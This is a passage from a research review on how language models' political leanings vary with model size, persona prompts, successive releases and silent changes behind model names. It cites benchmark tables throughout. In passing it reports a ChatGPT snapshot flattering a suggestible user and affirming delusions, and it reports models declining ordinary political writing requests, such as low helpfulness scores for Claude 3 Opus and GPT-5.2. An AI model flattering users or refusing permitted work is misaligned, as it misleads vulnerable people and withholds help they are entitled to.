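Peng and colleagues compared 43 models and found no significant effect of size among the open-weight ones. In a more recent study, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues told 43 models to pretend to be American voters and asked them 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of the US electorate. The questions covered eight issue areas, each scored so that the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1. The median voter is near 0.30.

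Several of these models came in more than one size. The table gives the simple average of each model's eight scores, and lower numbers are further left.

| Models | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 (mini) | −0.22 |
| Gemma | 0.08 (9B) | −0.13 (27B) |
| GPT-OSS | −0.10 (20B) | −0.11 (120B) |
| Llama 4 | 0.01 (Scout) | 0.05 (Maverick) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.14 (8B) | 0.17 (70B) |
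| GPT-5.4 | 0.08 (Nano), 0.03 (Mini) | 0.09 |

The larger version was clearly further left for GPT-4o and Gemma. For the other four, the versions differed by less than 0.1. These averages are rough because they weight an area with four questions the same as one with eight. Still, if size had a strong general effect, more than two of the six should have shown a clear difference.

The Llama 3.1 result is the most surprising, because the two sizes of Llama 3 had been far apart on the Wahl-O-Mat. The release, the questions and the instruction to act as a voter all differed, so any of them could explain the contrast.

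### GPT-5.4, Mini and Nano

OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its commercial models, but GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano are smaller and cheaper versions of GPT-5.4. The three models had similar average scores. Their scores were identical on healthcare, climate, government spending and executive orders, but differed on the other four areas.

| Issue area (2022 survey) | GPT-5.4 | Mini | Nano | Median voter |
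|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.60 | −0.34 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Immigration | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Police | 0.44 | 0.50 | −0.21 | 0.43 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

On abortion, GPT-5.4 and Nano were closer to strong Republicans than to strong Democrats, while Mini was to the left of the average strong Democrat. On policing, GPT-5.4 and Mini were close to the median voter, and Nano was further left than strong Democrats. Positions did not move steadily in one direction from Nano to Mini to GPT-5.4 in any of the four areas.

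Each area has only a few questions (six on abortion, four on immigration), so one or two different answers can change a score a lot. A second set of questions, from the 2024 edition of the survey, is a partial check on this. GPT-5.4 and Nano again had the same score on abortion (0.17), and Mini was again further left (−0.21). GPT-5.4 and Nano also matched on climate and welfare, where Mini was further left, and on taxes, where Mini was further right. If size determined the answers, Mini, the middle-sized model, probably wouldn't differ from the other two so often.

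Aldahoul and colleagues also had the models vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases. Two of the smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B and Calme 3.3 3B, were among the most liberal in both exercises, while GPT-5.4 was one of the most conservative on the bills.

Llama 3.2 1B's votes on bills are not good evidence of a political leaning. When the researchers reordered the answer options, its new votes matched its earlier ones no better than chance. It was among the most Republican-leaning models in a separate analysis of bills from a single Congress. Calme voted much more consistently, so inconsistency does not explain every exception.

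That separate analysis placed Llama 3.1 8B on the Democratic side and Llama 3.1 70B on the Republican side. This reversal is weaker evidence than the survey results. Most models were close to the dividing line, and many voted with each party about half the time. It is also often unclear from a short description of a bill which vote is liberal, whereas the political direction of a survey question is usually plain.

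### Default leaning and steerability

These comparisons all use a model's answers under one standard prompt. Steerability is how far those answers move when the prompt gives the model a different identity or point of view. Two models with the same default leaning can respond very differently to an instruction such as "answer as a retired police officer".

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 fictional people, such as "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics". It then calculated each model's coverage, the share of the compass that its answers reached across all the roles.

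Llama 3.1's answers covered 35% of the political compass at 8 billion parameters and 49% at 70 billion, while Qwen2.5's covered 14% at 7 billion and 37% at 72 billion. Most answers were still in the left-libertarian quarter at every size. The broad pattern was the same with 20,000 descriptions from another collection.

Coverage counts every position a model reaches, however rarely. Llama's coverage grew with size, but the average distance of its answers from their own centre fell slightly, from 1.52 to 1.45 points. The extra coverage came almost entirely from the authoritarian half of the compass. The larger Llama reached 50% of the right-authoritarian quarter, compared with 24% for the smaller one. A typical role therefore moved the larger Llama no further than the smaller one, but unusual roles took it to positions the smaller one never reached. In Qwen, both coverage and average distance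 rose with size, the latter from 0.76 to 1.28 points.

The researchers also added an explicit political label to each description. The table shows how much each label changed the compass score on average. Positive numbers are moves to the right or towards authoritarian views.

| Added label | Axis | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right-authoritarian" | Economic | +4.52 | +4.67 | +1.59 | +5.55 |
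| "Right-authoritarian" | Social | +3.71 | +7.18 | +1.36 | +6.88 |
| "Left-libertarian" | Economic | −0.74 | −1.02 | +2.83 | −1.77 |
| "Left-libertarian" | Social | −0.95 | −1.90 | −0.40 | −2.35 |

The larger model moved further in the intended direction in every row, although the two Llama models hardly differed in the first row. Qwen2.5 7B moved to the economic right when given the left-libertarian label. It may have associated "libertarian" with free markets rather than with the compass's social axis, but the experiment didn't test this.

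Although the larger models followed a label more closely, they were not more reliable in general. They were mostly more stable than the smaller ones when the researchers changed the order of the answer options, but not when the instructions were reworded. On the study's stability scale, where higher is better, Llama 3.1 scored 0.73 at 8 billion weights and 0.68 at 70 billion, and both sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.80.

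These within-family pairs test the effect of size better than a comparison of unrelated models, but the researchers note that developers may also post-train their small and large models differently. Two pairs also leave out the sizes in between. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) covered some of those sizes by testing Qwen2.5 with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. They told the models to endorse or reject a moral value, such as loyalty or fairness, before taking the compass test. Depending on the version of the experiment, a model answered for itself, predicted the answers of a person with those values, or acted as a political strategist trying to win that person's vote.

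The 32-billion-parameter model reversed its answers most often when the moral value changed from rejected to endorsed, and it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" most often. The 7-billion model did each of these least often, and the 14- and 72-billion models were generally in between. The 7-billion model's answers as a strategist also stayed closest to the answers it gave as itself. Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at playing an assigned role, which fits the contrast between the smallest model and the rest. But the 72-billion model was less responsive than the 32-billion model, so steerability does not increase with every step up in size.

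Model size may therefore matter to a company that puts a character or customer profile in its system prompt, even when the default scores are equal. If a small Qwen model stays near its usual answers in a pilot test, that result is a poor guide to how a larger Qwen model will answer in the same role.

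## Does the stance change from one release to the next?

A new release usually gets a somewhat different political score from the one it replaces. Most of these changes are small, and they vary in direction. Several studies found that newer versions of ChatGPT score further right, while a comparison of eight developers found that later models mostly score further left. Studies that pool many companies' models tend to find no common direction.

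### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with GPT-3.5 and offered GPT-4 to paying subscribers from March 2023. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) gave each model the Political Compass Test 100 times through the API. They used dated snapshots from March 2023, so each set of 100 runs came from one fixed model. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

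| Model | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −6.59 (0.78) | −6.07 (0.73) |
| GPT-4 | −5.40 (0.43) | −4.73 (0.34) |

Both models are clearly left-libertarian. The distance between them on the compass is

$$d = \sqrt{(6.59-5.40)^2 + (6.07-4.73)^2} = \sqrt{1.19^2 + 1.34^2} \approx 1.8$$

on axes that are each 20 points long. GPT-4 was also almost directly between GPT-3.5 and the centre. GPT-3.5 was 9.0 points from the centre and GPT-4 was 7.2.

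Weber and colleagues call the difference negligible, although it is statistically significant. With 100 runs per model, even a gap of about 0.2 points on the economic axis would be significant. It would also take only a few changed answers to produce the gap. Under Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction of the scoring formula, changing the answer to one economic statement from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by about 1.1 points, and doing the same for three social statements moves the social score by about 1.4.

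Still, someone who ran the test only once on each model would probably have noticed the difference. If we pick one run of each model at random, GPT-4 is further right on the economic axis about 91% of the time and less libertarian on the social axis about 95% of the time.

Milder answers alone could explain a move towards the centre from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 chose a "strongly" option 31% of the time and GPT-4 only 3%, but both agreed with statements 37% of the time. These percentages aren't conclusive, because they appear to include runs in which the model played a political role, and the same overall agreement rate could hide changes on individual statements.

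In two of the four political roles that Weber and colleagues assigned, the social score changed much more between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than it did by default. As an authoritarian left-winger, GPT-3.5 scored −2.95, which is on the libertarian side, while GPT-4 scored +2.21. As a libertarian right-winger, GPT-3.5 scored +1.88, which is on the authoritarian side, while GPT-4 scored −3.02. Upgrading would therefore have shifted a chatbot with either role by about five points on the social axis, compared with 1.3 points for a chatbot without a political role and about one point for the other two roles, authoritarian right and libertarian left. GPT-4 scored in the correct quadrant of the political compass in all four roles.

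### Later versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues at Peking University (2025) also used the Political Compass Test. They asked each of several models the questions more than 3,000 times, according to Desmarais's Euronews article *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*. The newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were still left-libertarian but scored significantly further right than older ones.

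That many repetitions give a very precise average. If the runs varied as much as GPT-3.5's did in Weber and colleagues' experiment, a gap of 0.04 points would be statistically significant with 3,000 runs per version. The result is therefore good evidence that the answers changed, at least with the researchers' wording, but the change could be too small for any user to notice.

Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, propose a standard procedure for comparing releases:

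1. Use dated model names, so that nobody can replace a model halfway through the comparison.
2. Give each model questionnaires of position statements, with several prompts.
3. Calculate both the size of each model's lean and the change from one model to the next, and test whether the change is larger than chance would produce.
4. Check how scores on different questionnaires correlate.
5. Assign the models political roles and see how much their answers depend on the exact instruction.

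The second step addresses a weakness of many earlier comparisons, which is that a shift that appears with only one wording could be a change in how the model reacts to that wording rather than in its stance. The fifth step would have detected the large change in role-play between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Aksoy and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and found clear shifts, with the newer models less left-leaning. This is only partly independent support for the earlier result, because the 2024 study's four researchers all worked on this one too. The design may also be much the same, since four models, two questionnaires, five role settings and 100 runs of each combination would produce exactly the 4,000 answers that the new study reports.

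OpenAI released several models between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Comparing only GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 therefore can't show which release changed the answers, or whether the score moved back and forth in between.

### A shift to the left

In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for most of the eight developers they studied. They used the same 62 statements but asked each model to write a short essay on every one. GPT-3.5 Turbo then classified each essay as agreeing with the statement, disagreeing or neutral. In a sample of 248 essays, its labels matched the researchers' on the basic direction 90% of the time.

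The researchers also told the models to write essays from extreme political positions and measured how much of the compass the essays covered. They call this area the model's Overton window, after the term for the range of ideas a society finds acceptable. The table shows their results for three companies.

| Company | Model | Economic | Social | Share of compass reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | −3.0 | −6.4 | 23.6% |
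| OpenAI | GPT-4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 45.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | −0.7 | −3.1 | 53.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | −0.4 | −3.2 | 56.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | −6.6 | −6.9 | 29.0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −1.9 | −3.6 | 29.7% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |
| Meta | Llama 2 | −2.0 | −1.2 | 1.7% |
| Meta | Llama 3 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 14.8% |
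| Meta | Llama 4 | −6.4 | −4.7 | 50.6% |

Only Meta's models moved steadily left. The oldest of Google's three models was the furthest left. OpenAI's models stayed near the economic centre from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini was far to the left. A comparison that stopped at GPT-4o would have shown OpenAI's models moving right on economics, as the other ChatGPT studies did.

Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 mini is also a poor test of whether the stance changed between releases. GPT-5 mini is a smaller, cheaper product, and the researchers ran it with a higher randomness setting because it didn't accept their usual one. For Meta, they compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so any effect of the new release can't be separated from any effect of size.

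Part of the apparent shift may come from newer models taking a position more often. Llama 2 reached less than 2% of the compass even when told to argue for extreme views, so it probably hedged or declined most of the time. Neutral essays pull a score towards the centre. If Llama 4 took sides on statements that Llama 2 avoided, it would score further left even if the two models had the same underlying leaning.

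The same caution applies to Anthropic's results. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had identical scores, +0.4 on the economic axis and +2.4 on the social axis, although one reached 0.3% of the compass and the other 51.4%. Two models that differ this much are unlikely to match to one decimal place on both axes. The match could be a copying error, or the scoring method may return these numbers for a model that takes almost no positions.

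The two ways of giving the test can also produce different scores for the same model. GPT-4 has an economic score of −5.4 in Weber and colleagues' multiple-choice version and −0.6 in the essay version. The two versions may have tested different snapshots of GPT-4, but the 4.8-point gap is four times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the multiple-choice version.

### Weekly questions for 36 weeks

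Comparing an old model with a new one can show that the stance changed, but not when. *Changing Tunes*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, followed leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks. The researchers wrote 200 questions on 12 political topics, based on actual changes in regulation, and collected the models' answers every week.

The answers were generally neutral but drifted to the right over the period. The drift was small overall and larger for some topics and models. It often coincided with the release of a new version, which suggests that much of the change happens in steps rather than gradually. Only weekly measurements can show this, and they also show how much the answers vary in weeks without a release.

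The models also became less certain and hedged more, and more hedging can produce a rightward drift by itself. Suppose a model gives left-leaning answers to 60 of 200 questions and neutral answers to the rest. If left-leaning answers score −1 and neutral ones 0, its average is −0.3. If it then hedges on 20 of those 60 questions, its average moves right to −0.2, though it still hasn't given any right-leaning answers. Counting the left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning answers separately would distinguish this from a shift toward right-leaning answers.

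The results of both *Changing Tunes* and the ChatGPT studies could therefore mean either that the models became more conservative or that they became less likely to take a position. These changes would seem quite different to a user who asks whether tariffs are a good idea.

### Paired topics, release by release

The most detailed published comparison of successive releases comes from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models treat opposing topics alike and proposes a training method to make them do so. Its benchmark has 50 pairs of topics with similar roles on the two sides of American politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. For each topic, the researchers ask a model to make a positive and a negative case, using five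 phrasings.

In one example, when asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms, including abuse, colonialism and persecution. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a more careful critique of particular doctrines, movements and governments.

A judge model, GPT-5.5, scores the answers in two ways. For "sentiment consistency", it compares the rhetoric of the two answers in a pair, looking for differences such as extra caveats for one side or a stricter standard of proof for the other. It rates each pair as having no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For "helpfulness consistency", it rates each answer separately as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful. The researchers turn both into percentages and average them.

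The second name is misleading. The judge rates each answer separately, so the score measures how helpful the answers are on average, not whether the model helps both sides equally. A model that fully helped with every left-wing topic and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped with everything.

Using both scores makes sense because a model that answers every political request with the same cautious survey of both sides would do well on sentiment but badly on helpfulness. A model that enthusiastically adopts whatever view the user asks for would tend to do the opposite.

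The table shows 19 of the 23 older and current models that they tested.

| Model | Average | Helpfulness consistency | Sentiment consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.8% | 53.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 52.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.2% | 66.8% | 27.6% |
| o3 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 86.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.1% | 72.3% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 50.8% | 35.4% |
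| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36.5% | 24.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.4% | 59.0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 62.5% | 34.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 85.3% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| Grok 3 | 54.4% | 78.5% | 30.4% |
| Grok 4 | 50.5% | 74.2% | 26.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.5% | 87.6% | 47.4% |
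| Grok 4.2 | 60.1% | 82.7% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.4% | 71.5% | 25.2% |

OpenAI's average fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 43.0% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. The helpfulness score dropped by 36 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which accounts for about 18 of the 22 points the average lost, while sentiment consistency dropped by 7. GPT-5.2 seems mainly to have become less likely to write what people asked for, and only somewhat less balanced in tone.

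The scores do not measure political direction. A model that is always harsher on conservative topics and a model that is always harsher on progressive ones could have the same score. GPT-5.2's low average therefore doesn't mean it was further left or right than GPT-5.

Claude 3 Opus has the highest sentiment consistency of the 19 models and by far the lowest helpfulness. It treats the two sides alike largely by giving neither much help. Later versions of Opus are more helpful, and both scores rise from version 4.1 to 4.7.

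Some rows aren't successive versions of the same product. OpenAI's o3 belongs to a separate line of models that reason at length before they answer, and Grok 4.1 Fast is a quicker variant of Grok. Grok 4.1 Fast has the highest average in the table, so the apparent rise and fall in Grok's scores depends heavily on that one variant. Grok's average still falls by almost 12 points from Grok 4.2 to Grok 4.3, a comparison that doesn't involve the Fast variant.

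The choice of judge also affects the scores. When Phan and colleagues had four models grade the same answers from GPT-5.5, the average score ranged from 46.2% to 57.6%. GPT-5.5 graded every model in the table, so a judge that is strict or lenient with everyone wouldn't distort the comparison. A judge that prefers its own company's style could distort it, but there is little sign of this. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers 6 points higher than the other three judges did on average, and the gap was slightly larger for Claude Opus 4.7's answers.

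The phrasing of a request can matter more than the release. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% for helpfulness when asked to "argue" a position, but 38% when asked how good or bad something was and told "Don't hold back!" That 52-point gap is larger than the gap between any two neighbouring Claude models in the table. The benchmark averages over the phrasings, so a user who always asks in the same way could notice a much larger change after an update than the table shows, or no change at all.

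Anthropic's paired requests allow a partial comparison between releases, because Phan and colleagues ran them on several new models and the 2025 results reported by Fortune cover some of those models' predecessors.

| Company | Older model (Fortune) | Newer model (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |

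GPT-5.5 did as well as GPT-5 on Anthropic's requests but scored 7.5 points lower on the Center for AI Safety's own benchmark. Grok's score fell sharply on Anthropic's requests but by only 2 points on the Center's benchmark. Different teams produced the older and newer figures, apparently with different judges, so part of Grok's fall may come from the grading. Testing Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 on the same requests with the same judge would show how much.

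### Is the change larger than the noise?

A model's answers vary from run to run, so two releases would get slightly different scores even if the model had not changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, in which the researcher takes two independent samples of answers from the same model and compares them in the same way as the two releases. The gap between the samples shows how much apparent change comes from noise. Kaplan also recommends calculating how large a change the test could have missed, which is essential for interpreting a result of "no change".

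Some models change their answers by chance much more often than others. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical prompts on moral questions. Claude gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time after two to four weeks, while GPT did so 85.6% of the time after an interval of days. At those rates, two runs of a 62-statement questionnaire would differ on about one answer for Claude and nine for GPT. Nine different answers in a single comparison of two GPT releases would therefore be very weak evidence that the stance had changed.

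Averages are steadier than individual answers, because random changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. Sakhawat and colleagues found that run-to-run noise accounted for only a small part of the differences between models' scores. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is about twice the standard deviation of a single run, which is too large to be chance with 100 runs per model.

Noise is only one yardstick. The table compares the shift between those two releases with the effects of changing the test itself.

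| What changes | Shift in compass score |
|---|---|
| Nothing: another run of GPT-3.5 | 0.8 on the economic axis (standard deviation) |
| The language of the test (Debevc and colleagues) | Often 0.5 to 0.8 |
| The release, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (Weber and colleagues) | 1.2 on the economic axis |
| The wording of the question, for Mistral 7B (Röttger and colleagues) | 2.4 on the economic axis |
| The format, from multiple choice to essays, for GPT-4 | 4.8 on the economic axis |

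The change in stance between releases is real but smaller than some effects of wording and format. This is less of a problem when both releases take exactly the same test, because any effect that is equal for both cancels out. But the effect may differ between releases. A new release could respond differently to a word such as "perceives", and on a test with only one wording, that would look like a political shift.

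Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, point out that studies of drift typically assume that the language of the test makes no difference. A company that serves Spanish speakers can't assume that a shift measured in English also occurred in Spanish.

Kaplan cites Naser (2026), who traced changes in moral values across releases of 14 models. Moral values are distinct from policy positions but connected to them, since someone who puts loyalty or authority first will often favour different policies from someone who puts fairness first. Kaplan notes that Naser and the other researchers who have tracked models from the outside don't state how small a change their tests could detect.

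*The Moving Target*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, compared the differences between releases with the difference expected if nothing had changed. It covered three successive generations of each of four open-weight families: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The researchers used five trustworthiness benchmarks with three prompt templates each, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual decisions. Neighbouring generations differed by much more than the no-change reference, even when the researchers left out any one benchmark or family. The study shows that models in the same family can behave differently from one generation to the next, but it can't show that their political stances changed, because the benchmarks weren't political.

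### Is there a common direction?

The evidence for a shift to the right is strongest for OpenAI. Weber and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Aksoy and colleagues found newer versions closer to the centre, and Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's essay-based results show the same shift on economics up to GPT-4o. However, the first three groups relied on the Political Compass Test, where milder answers look like a move to the right. OpenAI's later models seem to express left-leaning positions less strongly on that test, but it is less clear whether they take fewer left-leaning positions.

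There is no good evidence of a trend across the industry. *Changing Tunes* found a small, uneven rightward drift at three companies over eight months. The leftward trend Azzopardi and Moshfeghi reported depends partly on comparing models of different sizes. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of earlier and later versions, and six moved in each direction. Peng and colleagues found no significant effect of release date among 43 models. Brookings found that, except for Grok, the chatbots it tested had not changed significantly in response to the new politics in Washington.

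These last results don't show that stances are stable. In a test for a common trend, movements in opposite directions cancel out. The Brookings researchers used quizzes that place a person on a partisan scale, which miss any change that leaves the model in roughly the same place. They also looked for a response to one political event, and a model can change for other reasons.

Comparing releases that are far apart can also hide changes. On the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, GPT-4 averaged 40.8%, GPT-5 64.7% and GPT-5.2 43.0%, so testing only the first and last of these would miss the rise and fall between them. The missing tests may be impossible to run later. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that researchers can't find out what a model would have answered last year to a question nobody asked it at the time. They can do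 so with a dated snapshot, but only until the company withdraws it.

Two releases can have similar average scores and still behave differently. Timoneda found that Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 scored 5.10 and 4.72 overall but differed in which users they answered.

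## Can the stance change while the model's name stays the same?

A company can replace the model behind a name, or change the software around it, and users may see little or no sign of this. A researcher who questioned five chatbot setups twice a day in September and October 2026 found three such changes in a month. All three altered the chatbots' judgments of government policies.

### What a name refers to

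Programmers select a model in an API by name, and some names always refer to the same snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company never changes the weights or configuration behind a model ID, and that an updated model gets a new ID. A fixed name needn't contain a date. "claude-sonnet-4-6" refers to a fixed snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version.

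Companies deliberately switch other names to new models. OpenAI's *chat-latest* describes a name that refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company pointed this name to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, but doesn't describe how the answers changed. OpenAI lists no dated snapshots under the name, so researchers can't use it to return to an earlier version. Google also has "latest" names, which it switches with every new release after two weeks' notice by email. It says its "stable" models "usually don't change".

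A company can undermine a study by changing the model behind a name while the study is running. The Swedish writing-task study used a version of "GPT Chat Latest" that it dated to 5 May 2026. If this was OpenAI's chat-latest, the company had already replaced the May version in June, and it switched models again on 6 August, halfway through the data collection. The study's GPT results could then mix two models.

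A chat product has more parts that can change, including its system prompt, its search tool, its filters and the router that assigns each question to a model. The table shows how much control an outsider has over these parts.

| What the researcher uses | What the researcher can hold fixed | What the company can change |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed snapshot, through the API | The weights, the researcher's own system prompt and some settings | Request routing, safety classifiers and the software that picks each word |
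| A moving name, through the API | The researcher's own system prompt and some settings | All of the above, and the model itself |
| A chat product | The question, the account and the visible options | Nearly everything else |

Outsiders can fully control a model, its software and its settings only if they download it. Anthropic warns that updates to its serving software occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, even when the model snapshot is fixed. Companies also keep some settings out of researchers' control. For example, OpenAI doesn't let programmers set the randomness of GPT-6 Astra, so they can't lower it to reduce variation between runs.

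### An early warning from 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March but only 22.1% in June. When asked whether the United States would become more or less important in the world, the March version chose "less important", while the June version replied that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

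GPT-3.5 answered almost all of the 1,506 questions in both months, but 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions. When the researchers ran each version twice to measure noise, only 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

The paper doesn't report whether the changed answers moved left or right, so it shows that opinions changed but not that the political leaning did. Some of GPT-4's missing answers may also reflect a general decline in following instructions. When asked for a plain "yes" or "no" in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time. The June version complied only 0.5% of the time, mainly because it capitalised the word. A strict scoring program could count such an answer as missing.

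### Near-daily questions before the 2024 election

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. It used 573 questions about the candidates, the issues and the voting process, and asked each in 22 versions, some of which began with a phrase such as "I am a Democrat". With a few unrelated control questions, this made 12,638 prompts.

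The researchers had software turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and wording. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the model's average answer to the same question:

$$d_t = 1 - \frac{u_t \cdot \bar{u}}{\lVert u_t\rVert \, \lVert \bar{u}\rVert}$$

Here *u*ₜ is the list for day *t*, and *ū* is the average of the lists for all days. The distance *d* is 0 if the two point in the same direction. A lasting jump in *d* suggests that something changed on the day of the jump.

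Three jumps stood out, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last appeared only in GPT-4o, clearly because OpenAI switched the undated name "gpt-4o" from the May snapshot to the August one around that date.

Cen and colleagues could not explain the other two. The jump on 3 September appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, including a dated snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two rival companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day. The researchers had also switched to a different Perplexity model around that date, so an edit to their own software may have caused the jump, although they don't suggest this.

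The jumps also reflected changes in wording more than in politics. Before 3 September, when asked about vote shares, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically wrote that an accurate prediction was not possible. Afterwards it apologised first and then declined in much the same terms. This kind of measure changes with a new opening phrase as well as with a new opinion, so someone has to read the answers to tell which caused a jump.

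Answers also varied on days without a jump, even though the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero. When asked about recent stories that might hurt Joe Biden, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote about his approval ratings and his son's business dealings on one day, and about classified documents, his age and inflation on another. The model had no internet access, so changes in the news can't have caused the difference.

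### One ChatGPT name, tested twice

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger change under a single name, though it studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories rather than its politics. Another model played a suggestible user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. A judge model scored ChatGPT's replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

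In mid-August 2025, the model behind the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" scored about ten times as high for harmful behaviour as for helpful behaviour. In early October, the model behind the same name scored higher for helpful behaviour, by a similar factor. GPT-4o's scores were about the same on both dates, so a change in the test or the judge is unlikely to explain the reversal. OpenAI says the name points to the GPT-5 snapshot that ChatGPT currently uses, so a new snapshot is the most obvious explanation, though the study can't confirm it. The reversal in this behaviour doesn't imply that political answers also changed.

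API results were also a poor guide to the chat product's behaviour. GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI offered the API version for testing the website's model. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference, with the higher score on the website. Kirgis and colleagues list several possible reasons, including different system prompts, filters and compression. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model, and the researchers found no indication that the API did the same.

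### Five chatbots, twice a day for 30 days

Most people use language models through chat products, which *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested directly. The five configurations were Mistral's chatbot in Think mode, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at High and Max effort. The study ran from 13 September to 12 October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections.

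The chatbots scored 40 actions of the Obama, Biden and two Trump administrations from −5 to +5 for their effect on the flourishing of Americans over 50 years. The actions included the Affordable Care Act and the closure of the foreign aid agency USAID. The chatbots also scored 15 hypothetical reforms, such as abolishing the Electoral College, from 1 to 5 for the size of their benefit. They gave a confidence rating and a short comment with every answer. Vasilyev ran both lists twice in a row each day, in fresh temporary chats, and collected 16,500 judgments.

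The main measure is the average gap between two scores for the same item. If a chatbot gives the Affordable Care Act +3 in one run and +4 in another, the gap is 1.

| Comparison, for the 40 presidential actions | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day, identical prompt | 0.27 to 0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 (Mistral about 1.0) |
| Different models, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |
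| Opus 5 High and Opus 5 Max, same day | 0.38 |

For most of the chatbots, retesting after 25 days changed the score less than switching to another company's model did. Much of the 25-day gap is variation between runs rather than lasting change, because two runs on the same day already differed by 0.27 or more.

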